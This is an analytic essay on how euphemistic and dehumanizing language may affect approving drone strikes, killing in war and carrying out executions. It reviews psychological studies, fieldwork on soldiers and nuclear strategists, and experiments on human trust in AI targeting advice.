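Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that Bandura's theory fits only some violence. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator does not want to hurt the victim but does so to achieve something else. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them* gives the example of shooting someone to steal their money. In moral violence, the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves to suffer. By their account, dehumanization would make instrumental violence easier by making the perpetrator indifferent to the victim, but it would not have this effect on moral violence, where the perpetrator wants the victim to feel guilt and pain and to understand why they are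 being punished.

In one of their five experiments, some of the 101 participants rated how much they approved of drone strikes that kill Islamic State terrorists, and others rated strikes that cause "collateral damage to innocent Iraqi civilians". They then rated how capable the terrorists or civilians were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating. People who saw less of a mind in the civilians tended to approve more of strikes that killed them (*r* = −0.34). Approval of strikes on terrorists was not reliably related to how much of a mind people saw in them (*r* = 0.11). With only about fifty people in each group, the study could have missed a modest relationship for terrorists, but the two correlations differed reliably.

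These correlations can't show which came first, so another experiment varied the description of the victim. Participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a "man". Others read that he was John, aged 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. They rated their willingness from 1 to 7:

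| Reason for breaking his thumb | "Man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| His crimes | 4.04 | 4.13 |

Describing people as less than human made a reliable difference when the reason was money but not when it was punishment. However, the direct test of whether the effect depended on the reason fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.086), so this is only suggestive evidence for the theory.

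The word "man", with no further description, is closer to targeting language than any animal insult. The invented nomination card refers to a "commander (male)" and "two civilians", with no names, ages or character traits. If Rai and colleagues are right, this lack of detail could make approval easier even though nobody chose a degrading word.

They also found that planning to harm someone can change how human the person seems. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated the stranger's mind lower than participants who imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46 out of 5). Webber describes a related experiment by Castano and Giner-Sorolla, in which people dehumanized the victims of a historical atrocity more when their own group had caused the deaths. So if crews said "bugsplat", they may have adopted the word because of the killing, which would fit the word's timing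 better than the idea that it led them to kill.

### Called vermin, treated as guilty

The psychologist Harriet Over, writing in 2021, and Johannes Lang, who has studied violence in the Nazi camps, make a broader objection. As Landry and colleagues summarize it, perpetrators who call their victims animals often behave as though they know the victims are human. They humiliate them and call them criminals and traitors, which only makes sense if the victims are people. On this view, calling people "vermin" is an insult that expresses hatred rather than a belief that they are not human.

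Some experimental evidence supports Over's account. In her research with Florence Enock, people who read animal slurs about a group took them to mean that its members had undesirable but human traits, such as corruption and arrogance. The British drone crew member's description of Islamic State fighters as his easiest enemy also fits her account better than Bandura's, because he was accusing them of murder and slavery.

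The historical argument is good evidence about the people who humiliated the victims, but it is less convincing about people who never met the victims and so had no chance to humiliate them. Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy rather than increased officials' hatred. An officer who approves a strike from a short brief has more power than a member of the public, but may be almost as far from the victim.

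### Dehumanization or dislike?

Defenders of the theory reply that recognizing some human abilities in a person doesn't mean granting them full human standing. A devout Nazi could know that Jews belonged to the human species and still think they lacked some moral quality of "true" humans. Dehumanization could then support moral violence too, by making an enemy seem incurably evil. Fincher and colleagues raised a similar objection against Rai's team. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered that the broader definition was vague and that they had kept theirs narrow on purpose.

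Landry and colleagues tested whether dehumanization predicts support for violence apart from dislike. They combined 88 sources with 128,022 participants in total. Many of the studies used the "Ascent of Man" scale, on which people rate how evolved a group is using five silhouettes, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright human. Support for violence correlated more strongly with dehumanization (r = 0.35) than with dislike (r = 0.16). When the analysis included both, dehumanization still predicted support (β = 0.30) and dislike no longer did (β = 0.04). This means that among people who disliked a group equally, those one standard deviation higher on dehumanization were about 0.3 standard deviations higher on support for violence.

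Most of the dislike measures covered only general negative feeling, such as how warm or cold people felt towards a group, which is a weak stand-in for the hatred Over and Lang have in mind. Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples, including Russians and Ukrainians about each other, and Israelis and Palestinians about each other a month after the attack of 7 October 2023. This time they also measured contempt, anger, disgust, hatred and beliefs about the other group's immorality. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme violence in every sample, from β = 0.14 among Indian Hindus to 0.40 among Ukrainians.

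They also asked 1,180 people who had given low ratings whether they meant the ratings literally, and 59 percent said yes. This counts against the view that such talk is always metaphorical, but the literal option said that "in some sense" the group was truly less than human, so someone who meant only that terrorists behave monstrously could have chosen it.

Finally, the researchers ran an experiment with 753 Americans, using an intervention that earlier research had found to reduce both dehumanization and support for violence. They conclude that dehumanization can promote this support, not merely accompany it. However, their statistical analysis used measures taken at the same time, so it can't firmly establish which attitude changed first. Every study in the paper also measured support for violence rather than violent behavior.

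Some of Landry and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Rai and colleagues. Americans who dehumanized Islamic terrorists, Russian soldiers and paedophiles were more willing to see them killed, and many people would say that at least two of those groups deserve punishment. But the teams measured different beliefs. Rai's participants rated whether terrorists can plan, suffer and hate, while Landry's rated how human terrorists are. A person can consistently believe that a terrorist has a capable mind and is less than human. People who rate enemies as less human are probably more likely to support killing them, even if people who doubt their enemies' mental abilities are not.

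### Animal words, objects and track numbers

Following Nick Haslam, psychologists distinguish two forms of dehumanization: animalistic, which denies people the qualities that separate humans from animals, and mechanistic, which treats them as objects or automatons. "Bugsplat" and "vermin" are animalistic, while "object" and "track 0417" are closer to the mechanistic form.

French and Jack (2015), in *Dehumanizing the Enemy*, describe how armies have used propaganda that likens enemies to animals, and training that avoided the word "kill" and taught troops to "neutralize targets" instead. They draw on the military psychologist Dave Grossman for much of this. His account shows that armies thought such language useful, but it doesn't compare soldiers who heard it with those who didn't.

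Nearly all the evidence on open dehumanization concerns the animalistic form, in which people are likened to animals. Some questionnaires include an item on whether a group is "mechanical and cold, like a robot", but that is an opinion about character. An approver can know a man only by a number on a screen, such as track 0417, without holding any such opinion of him.

Webber's experiment with numbered woodlice comes closest to testing the effect of a track number, and his code 1A0042 could pass for one on a military display. The closest test with people is the experiment about a stranger's thumb, but it gave John an age, appearance and personality as well as a name, while the other description said only "man". Neither experiment replaced a person's name with a number and kept everything else the same.

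A name on a nomination might even have the opposite effect from the one it had with woodlice. Analysts seem more likely to know who the man is if the nomination calls him "Qari Munib" than if it calls him "track 0417", so a careful officer could be readier to approve the named strike. Anyone testing the effect of track numbers would therefore have to tell the approver, in both versions, how certain the identification is.

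### Is approving a strike instrumental or moral violence?

Before their drone experiment, Rai and colleagues asked 96 people to rate strikes as moral violence and as instrumental violence, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Strikes that kill terrorists averaged 3.95 for moral violence and 2.65 for instrumental violence. Strikes that kill civilians averaged 2.14 for moral violence and 4.09 for instrumental violence. But the participants were members of the public, and a single strike can kill both terrorists and civilians.

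Official procedure is mostly instrumental, since officers following doctrine select targets for what they do for the enemy, not for what they deserve. The rocket commander on the invented card is listed because his death should stop rockets. If he surrendered an hour before the strike, an officer who wanted to stop the rockets would gladly cancel it, while an officer who wanted him punished might be disappointed. Some officers surely have both motives, especially after an attack on their own people.

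The two motives make different labels important. These are the effects that Rai's theory would predict for changes to the invented card:

| Change to the card | Officer wants to stop the rockets | Officer wants to punish the commander |
|---|---|---|
| A track number replaces the commander's name | Easier to approve | Little effect |
| The card calls the commander "vermin" | Easier, if it makes the officer overlook his mind | Little effect |
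| The card lists civilians he has murdered | Little effect through dehumanization | Easier to approve |
| The card gives no personal details about the two civilians | Easier to approve | Easier to approve |

Landry and colleagues would expect "vermin" to matter in both columns. The list of murders is a claim of fact, like a status label.

The last row is the same in both columns because the deaths of the people downstairs are instrumental even if the officer hates the commander. The officer has no reason to think they deserve to die. "Two civilians" is accurate and contains no animal word, but it omits that they are, for example, the commander's mother and a six-year-old boy. Of the changes in the table, restoring that detail is the most worth testing, provided somebody knows who is in the house.

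## What soldiers, drone crews and executioners report

The people in these experiments only imagined breaking a thumb or believed they were grinding up woodlice. Researchers have also listened to how some soldiers and prison staff who have killed people talk about it. But no researcher assigned them their words, so it is hard to tell whether different words would have changed what they felt or did.

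### A year among nuclear strategists

In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons with 47 other college teachers. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move in and out of government and work out theories of deterrence and nuclear war. She then spent a year at their university center, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at different stages of training. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) describes how learning their language affected her.

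A "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant incinerating cities. The men who talked this way were mostly charming and decent, and Cohn liked many of them. Although she thought their work fundamentally destructive and was on guard against their euphemisms, she could discuss the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She grew less afraid of nuclear war as she took part in more of these conversations.

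She gives several reasons for the change. The acronyms were fun to say (submarine-launched cruise missiles were "slick'ems"), and decoding them took up attention that might have gone to the war. Mastering the words felt like controlling the weapons. Anyone who spoke the language took the perspective of someone using nuclear weapons rather than someone being attacked with them.

Bandura's theory describes only part of what happened to Cohn. Much of what she lost was fear of dying in a nuclear war, which is different from guilt about planning one. Losing sight of the victims is closer to moral disengagement. But she still thought American nuclear policy "desperately misguided" at the end, so the language seems to have changed her feelings and attention more than her judgment of the policy. She had no strike to approve, so her experience doesn't show whether the language would have changed a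 decision.

As IGCC (2025), the University of California institute that hosted the conference behind Cohn's working paper, notes, Cohn argued that the language let strategists put off grappling with the weapons' deadly consequences. She also doubted that blunter words would fix much, because the underlying theory counted only weapons. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and destroying an enemy missile takes two warheads. An attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, so even in blunt words the attacker "ends up worse off" under the theory, although the other country has just suffered a thousand nuclear explosions. The Haymaker success rate had a similar fault, since it left out the unintended dead whatever anyone called them.

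Cohn also suspected that the strategists' language mostly served to hide that officials had reached their decisions for other reasons. Other newcomers told her they soon stopped noticing the language and no longer thought it was the problem. They may have been right, or the language may have affected them so thoroughly that they couldn't notice its effect.

Cohn's fieldwork can't separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the setting in which she learned it. The workshop provided luxurious rooms, a large honorarium and lunches with prominent political figures, any of which could make a newcomer feel at ease with the hosts' subject. There was no comparison group that learned the same strategy in plain English. The strategists were also planning for a war that had not happened, so Cohn could not observe how they would live with having approved one.

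### "Kill talk"

Janet McIntosh, a linguistic anthropologist at Brandeis University, studied people much closer to the killing. An excerpt in Asia Times from her book *Kill Talk* (2025) draws on conversations with American veterans, glimpses of Marine Corps boot camp, memoirs and a documentary. By "kill talk" she means language in which speakers refuse to acknowledge the full humanity of the people soldiers may kill, or the loss those people suffer. It includes jargon, slurs, profanity and chants.

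Euphemism is only a small part of the language soldiers report. A veteran whom McIntosh calls Jay remembered recruits greeting each other on the path by yelling "Kill!" Elsewhere the word could mean "yes" or "great", and in the documentary recruits chant it while sweeping a floor. This is hard to reconcile with the account French and Jack take from Dave Grossman, in which trainers carefully avoided the word. Practice may have differed between services or decades. Either way, a word can lose its force through repetition as well as avoidance, so putting "kill" on a nomination card might have little effect on a Marine who shouted it routinely in training.

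Infantry tend to use phrases such as "neutralizing a threat" when they talk to superiors or want to sound professional, but slurs and profanity are common elsewhere in combat. The same soldier could use a mild word on the radio and a degrading one among friends, so an official record full of "neutralized" would show little about how the people who wrote it thought of the dead.

McIntosh argues that this language makes war easier to wage by giving soldiers some detachment from it. Levi, an Iraq veteran, told her that he hadn't just seen his buddy "take out an insurgent", he had seen him "execute a man". He thought that sanitized and dehumanizing words helped soldiers override a deep aversion to killing. His two descriptions differ in substance as well as tone, because "insurgent" labels the man's status and "execute" suggests that he was helpless when he died. If so, the milder phrase may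 have concealed a crime, and replacing "take out" with "kill" would not have revealed it.

Prince Harry, who served in Afghanistan as a forward air controller and an Apache pilot, gave a similar explanation in his 2023 memoir. He pictured the 25 Taliban he killed as chess pieces and wrote, "You can't really harm people if you think of them as people." He also called them "Bads" whom he had removed before they could kill "Goods". The chess image dehumanizes the dead, while describing them as a threat to "Goods" justifies killing them, and his account can't show which made it easier to fire.

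The people giving these accounts are looking back, and some have strong reasons to criticize what they remember. Jay, whom McIntosh met at a veterans' writing workshop, regrets joining the Marines. Veterans who never think about language, or who are content with their service, might explain their behaviour differently. McIntosh also doesn't compare units that used more and less kill talk, so her work can't establish that it led anyone to kill more people. She is fairly careful about this, and writes that detachment can "potentially" increase military force.

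McIntosh has more direct evidence of the later harm to veterans. Some feel remorse for what they called people as well as for what they did to them, even though the words may have helped in combat. Her example is wartime epithets, and it seems less likely that many veterans feel remorse for having said "neutralize".

### Prison staff and executions

Execution staff kill in physical safety, as drone crews do, so fear for their own lives can't explain their distress. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups of staff in penitentiaries in three Southern states, using all eight of Bandura's mechanisms:

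| Group | Part in executions | Moral disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Execution teams | Carry them out | Highest on justification, denial of personal responsibility and dehumanization |
| Support teams | Comfort the condemned prisoner and the victims' families | Lowest |
| Other guards | None | Low, but higher than the support teams |

Osofsky had done 246 interviews by the time he graduated in 2003, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* summarizes the result as disengagement rising with closeness to the execution. But the support teams disengaged less than guards who had no part in executions, even though the teams were more closely involved. Whether someone's job is to kill or to comfort seems to matter more than closeness. For strikes, this suggests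 asking what each person has to do as well as how far away the target is.

Euphemistic labelling is not listed among the mechanisms on which the execution teams scored highest. Bandura's later encyclopedia article, *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, says that the teams used all the mechanisms, but the staff he quotes mostly talk about duty and the division of labour. Each member of a strap-down team secures one part of the body. A guard at San Quentin prison in California who had strapped down prisoners' legs in 126 executions said, "I wasn't the executioner." According to La Nación, Osofsky observed that team members never really talk about this part of their work, even with one another. People who don't discuss killing have little need for a euphemism for it, although they may still use one in their own thoughts.

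Calling this "disengagement" also prejudges what these people are doing. In *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* (2018), a review of Bandura's book on the theory, Dahl and Waltzer argue that somebody who accepts a harmful act may be weighing one moral principle against another. McAlister and colleagues counted it as disengagement when survey respondents said that military force is justified if it prevents more suffering than it causes. But a person can sincerely believe that about the D-Day landings. In Dahl and Waltzer's own research, people often felt conflicted about sacrificing one life to save five, even when they decided it was permissible.

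By the same argument, an executioner who says that executions protect the public may be excusing himself or may believe it, and he would get the same score either way. This seems a fair objection to counting every justification as disengagement. It is less convincing for the San Quentin guard, who wasn't weighing principles when he described his role narrowly.

Questionnaires on euphemism have a related weakness. The course notes *Moral Disengagement* quote an item from Bandura's widely used questionnaire for children: "Slapping and shoving someone is just a way of joking." A child who agrees expresses a belief about slapping, but the answer doesn't show which words the child uses or whether those words make slapping easier. Answers to all 32 items also formed a single statistical factor, so a child's total score can't isolate the effect of euphemism.

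Staff may not have been entirely candid with Osofsky. *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*, in Psychiatric News, reports that only two people refused when he interviewed 50 death-row staff for an earlier project. But La Nación reports that Burl Cain, whom it describes as head of the execution team, collaborated on the research. Cain was the prison's warden, and some staff may have hesitated to admit doubts to a researcher who was working with their boss. Little other research is available for comparison. Chiappetta and Johnson note in *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars* that researchers have difficulty getting access to execution teams.

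An execution team, like a drone crew, carries out a decision that somebody else has made. The juror who votes for a death sentence is more like the person who approves a strike. Bandura describes jurors who believe the sentencing instructions compel their decision, expect appeal judges to settle the matter, and doubt that the execution will ever happen. A retiring warden thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to carry them out. The jurors' beliefs do not depend on euphemism, and a strike approver might similarly rely on the lawyer who cleared the target or the crew who could still abort, even if the card says "kill".

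### What continuing distress shows

Some people who carry out or witness executions suffer badly, which is surprising if mild words protect them from guilt. NPR (2022) interviewed people from 13 states whose work had required them to witness executions, and none expressed support for the death penalty afterwards. Their reason was often the toll on staff. In South Carolina, a former executioner died by suicide and two execution team members sued the corrections department, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties*. The two team members are permanently disabled by post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression from the work.

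This seems to conflict with the justifications that Osofsky and colleagues heard from execution teams. But people still doing a job have more need to defend it than people who have left, and those who agree to talk to a reporter may be more troubled than their colleagues. One of Bandura's interviewees fell somewhere in between. His first execution affected him but the next two or three didn't, and he said, "It affected me that it didn't affect me."

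Distress among people who use euphemisms doesn't prove that the euphemisms fail to reduce it. Suppose 20 of 100 crew members are distressed in a force that says "neutralize". With plain words, the number might have been 30, which would mean the euphemism reduced distress without eliminating it, or it might still have been 20. A survey of that force alone can't show which is true, however large its sample, because it includes no comparable crews who used plain words.

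I think a more likely explanation for drone crews is that the vocabulary has little effect on them because they watch the result, as did the British pilot Lee interviewed. Bandura similarly says that the label "capital punishment" eases the qualms of people who consider executions in the abstract. If this explanation is right, the crews' distress would be poor evidence of how a card affects a commander.

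A count of distressed crew members would also mix different problems. Long shifts can exhaust people who never fire. PTSD and moral injury can overlap but are not the same, since someone may have nightmares about a strike without thinking it was wrong. To judge the claim about euphemisms, researchers would have to ask crew members separately about exhaustion, intrusive memories and guilt, and record what each person had seen.

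### Permission, coping or membership

Mild words could affect killing in three ways. They could make it easier beforehand, help people live with it afterwards, or do neither and merely show that the speaker belongs to the profession. Each possibility predicts something different:

| Main function | Who would use mild words most | What switching to plain words would change |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | People about to approve a strike they feel uneasy about | Fewer approvals |
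| Coping | People who have already approved one, especially if it went badly | More distress later, with the same approvals |
| Membership | Anyone talking to colleagues, including newcomers who have never approved a strike | How competent the speaker seems |

These accounts most clearly support the membership explanation. When Cohn asked the strategists questions in ordinary English, they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. Saying "peace" marked a person as a soft-headed activist. She switched to jargon because she disliked being patronized, not to relieve guilt. McIntosh's infantry also changed their language depending on their audience, which fits membership better than a private need for comfort.

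The execution research offers some support for the coping explanation. According to Bandura, support staff become more disengaged as they take part in more executions, which suggests that disengagement can follow involvement. But he attributes the change to hearing victims' families describe the murders, which gives staff new information about the prisoner's crime rather than a new vocabulary. If the finding comes from comparing staff who had attended few executions with others who had attended many, it could also arise because people who couldn't bear the work had left.

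The evidence for permission is the weakest, because most of it comes from people who had already taken part. Execution team members may have held their views before they joined. Most of the staff in Osofsky's earlier interviews worked on death row by choice, and someone with strong objections probably wouldn't apply. In *Moral Disengagement in Legal Judgments*, Neal and Cramer look at an earlier stage and ask whether moral disengagement plays a role in forensic psychologists' willingness to assess if a prisoner is mentally competent to be executed. That is the right stage to look for permission, but agreeing to assess a prisoner is very different from killing one, and moral disengagement covers much more than wording.

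Following the same officers over time would help more than comparing groups again. A researcher could record how they describe strikes, at work and at home, before they have approved one, after their first, and after one that killed civilians. If mild words became more common only after civilian deaths, that would suggest officers use them to cope. If officers used them from the first week but dropped them at home, it would be more likely that they use them to fit in with the group. Early use followed by more approvals would be consistent with the words making strikes easier to approve. But less squeamish officers might both prefer the jargon and approve more strikes, and ruling that out would require assigning the words at random.

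### Should approving a strike hurt?

If mild wording does make approving a strike less distressing, there is a decent case for keeping it. Armies ask some people to make lethal decisions repeatedly, and an officer broken by guilt is unfit to judge the next case. He might refuse a justified strike and leave friendly troops under fire, or approve one quickly to get it over with. If the most conscientious officers burn out first, their replacements may be people who feel less. French and Jack think recruits must learn to put some powerful moral responses aside temporarily, while keeping the moral sense that produces them.

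After the Second World War, Brigadier General S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of soldiers had tried to shoot to kill. Critics have challenged his methods, but the US military believed him and changed its training. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, whom French and Jack quote, says that more soldiers fired in Korea and Vietnam, and that combat-related psychological disorders also soared. Training was only one of many differences between those wars. Still, if Smith is right, making it easier for soldiers to kill did not reduce the psychological harm to those who killed, and may have led to more soldiers being harmed.

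The argument against mild wording is that expecting to feel guilty makes officers more careful with people who have no say in the decision. Even when a strike would be lawful, an officer who expects to feel no guilt has one less reason to ask whether it could wait until a family at the site has left.

But people can be distressed by killing and still do it, so making approvers miserable would not by itself make them careful. French and Jack cite the historian Christopher Browning's study of a German police battalion that murdered Jewish women, children and old people in Poland. Most of the men were not eager killers, and they suffered psychologically. Their commanders excused some men, yet the largest group did whatever they were asked and felt sorrier for themselves than for their victims.

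An approver should feel some guilt but not be overwhelmed by it. I think the amount matters less than whether it changes with the facts. To use invented figures, an officer's reluctance might be 2 out of 10 for a strike on the rocket commander alone and 8 for the same strike with a child downstairs. If the wording halves both numbers, to 1 and 4, the officer is less reluctant but still feels that the second strike is worse. If the wording makes both numbers 2, the officer no longer feels that difference. "Collateral damage" risks this second effect because it need not mention the child, while "neutralize the commander" at least refers to the same man in both cases.

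Restraint matters before approval, but much of the care that protects staff can come afterwards. An army could put "a six-year-old boy" on the card and still give the officer time off, counselling and colleagues to talk to. The two South Carolina men complained that the department had pressured them to take part in executions without mental health support, and a gentler name for the procedure would not have addressed that complaint.

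Coping with deaths by thinking of the dead as "collateral damage" works less well for an officer who approves strikes every day, because the officer may think the same way when reading the next day's target card.

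## Experiments on people deciding with machine advice

Researchers could not assign veterans or execution teams their vocabulary, but they can control every word on a simulated targeting screen. Several research teams have built simulations in which people, many of them soldiers or cadets, make imaginary targeting decisions with advice from a machine. Most of these teams studied whether people trust machines too much or too little, and paid less attention to wording.

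Automation bias means following a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. Algorithm aversion means trusting advice less because it comes from a machine. Either can lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it with their own mistaken judgement.

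### Machine or human advice

The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in his blog post *AI for Military Support*, doesn't name the system they copied.

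Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was especially clear when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

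The moral-buffer argument predicts the opposite, especially when civilians will die and there is more blame to share. But the result could have occurred without participants' consciences being more active. They may have thought the machine was less accurate, or expected harder questions after following it, since an officer who kills ten civilians on a colleague's advice can say that a trained professional had checked.

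Neither the lower approval rate nor the effect of extra detail shows whether the decisions were better. Extra detail could help an officer catch an error or make a false nomination more convincing. A reader who commented on Schneier's post wrote that the detail appeared only in the second experiment. If so, another difference between the two experiments could have contributed to the gap's disappearance.

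The result seems to conflict with the accounts of unnamed Israeli officers, who described approving Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think those early reports were probably wrong. But the survey result and the officers' accounts could both be true, because survey respondents have no commander demanding more targets, and an officer who trusts a machine less than a colleague may still approve most of what it recommends.

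Officers' reluctance to approve nominations also protects few people if the number of nominations grows fast enough. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in scale with a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and a machine that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the human nominations and 40 percent of the machine's (both rates are invented for this example), a year of human nominations would lead to 80 strikes, and the machine's nominations would lead to the same number in four days.

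Two American studies found little difference between human and machine advisers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. The cadets had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After answering, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it in 6.5 percent of rounds with an AI and 6.1 percent with a human, a difference that chance could easily explain.

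The cadets responded much more to a line about testing. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 percent when it was "still undergoing testing". Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had read. But the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others.

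*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the cadets knew their advisers well. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant that helped gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a person for 21 of them and a humanoid robot for the other 41. Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with 4 million.

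The assistant then recommended minimizing total deaths. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser changed their answer, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot. When the assistant next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. The groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the effects of robot and human advice. Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, and no control group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

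### When the advice is wrong

The strongest evidence of overtrust comes from two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. One took place in a laboratory with 135 people from a university, and the other took place online with 423 people. Participants, who weren't selected for military experience, played drone operators after being reminded that mistakes could kill children.

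In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had contained enemies or civilians, and a robot agreed or disagreed. They answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had said beforehand that it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know that its responses were random.

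| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, participants followed its advice on whether to kill in most cases, even though the advice was random. They had some reason to defer, since the images went by quickly, their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 percent, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Those who kept their first answer had started out more confident.

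Participants changed their decisions in both directions, from killing to sparing and from sparing to killing. Those who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their decision than those who had first seen enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game. The experiments show that people deferred to a machine, but not that its advice made them more lethal overall.

The robot's manner made little difference. In the online experiment, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9 percent of disagreements, and to a machine that showed its answer in a text box, which is much closer to a real targeting screen, in 65.1 percent. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so a stranger who claimed some skill with images might have persuaded just as many people.

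Kahn and colleagues found the West Point cadets harder to mislead than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25. Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets changed to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the statistical model predicts that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would follow it.

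Military training may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. With only two possible answers, the public did barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores. However, the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

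Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably exaggerates the groups' distrust. They say the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the cadets' 516 trials are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 = 519). If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with them, cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it were counted as rejecting correct advice.

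Military training doesn't fully remove the problem. In *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, military cadets and officers played drone operators who decided whether to bomb a position, with or without AI support. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, and participants were more likely to make those mistakes with its support than without it. Time pressure didn't increase the effect, although the researchers had expected it to. This counts against a simple version of the worry about 20-second reviews, in which hurry alone makes people approve whatever the machine suggests. It is weaker evidence about an officer reviewing the fiftieth name of the night, who is tired as well as rushed.

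### Feeling less responsible

The moral-buffer argument concerns people's feeling of responsibility rather than errors of judgement such as following bad advice. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes pessimists' fear that soldiers will take less care to prevent things from going wrong if they can blame a machine.

In a Belgian experiment reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

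Bandura's theory predicts that people who feel less responsible will do harm more easily, but the cadets felt less responsible even when the conservative AI urged restraint. If its advice led to fewer attacks, as seems likely, they also did less harm. Perhaps sharing responsibility makes it easier to do whatever the adviser recommends. If so, an army could reduce civilian deaths by using a cautious system, even though its users would feel less responsible.

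The experiment also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. Psychologists often measure this indirectly by asking people to judge the delay between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when people feel they caused the effect. On this indirect measure, the cadets' sense of agency was higher in morally difficult situations than in easier ones. This doesn't conflict with the fall in responsibility, which was found by comparing working with an AI to working alone.

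The participants in *Split-Second Decisions* also felt less responsible when deciding with an AI, especially under high time pressure. When the AI made a mistake, they seem to have adjusted their sense of responsibility, presumably upwards. An obvious error may remind people that the decision is theirs, but a mistake like the one in Minab does not, because the false label looks like the true ones.

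Neither abstract mentions a human adviser for comparison. People who act on a colleague's recommendation probably feel less responsible too, and may be right to, since the colleague bears some of the responsibility. To show that a *machine* weakens the sense of responsibility, an experiment would need a group that received the same advice from a person.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't blame me* that the number of choices mattered. They asked 274 people online to supervise a delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one of them. The AI greyed out only unsafe actions until the last emergency, when every action led to a crash.

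Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible afterwards than those who could choose from two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ reliably from one another. Those with one option also decided faster and made fewer mistakes, because the one action left was the correct one in the first nine emergencies. Everyone could reject all the actions, but participants did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, since that couldn't save the drone.

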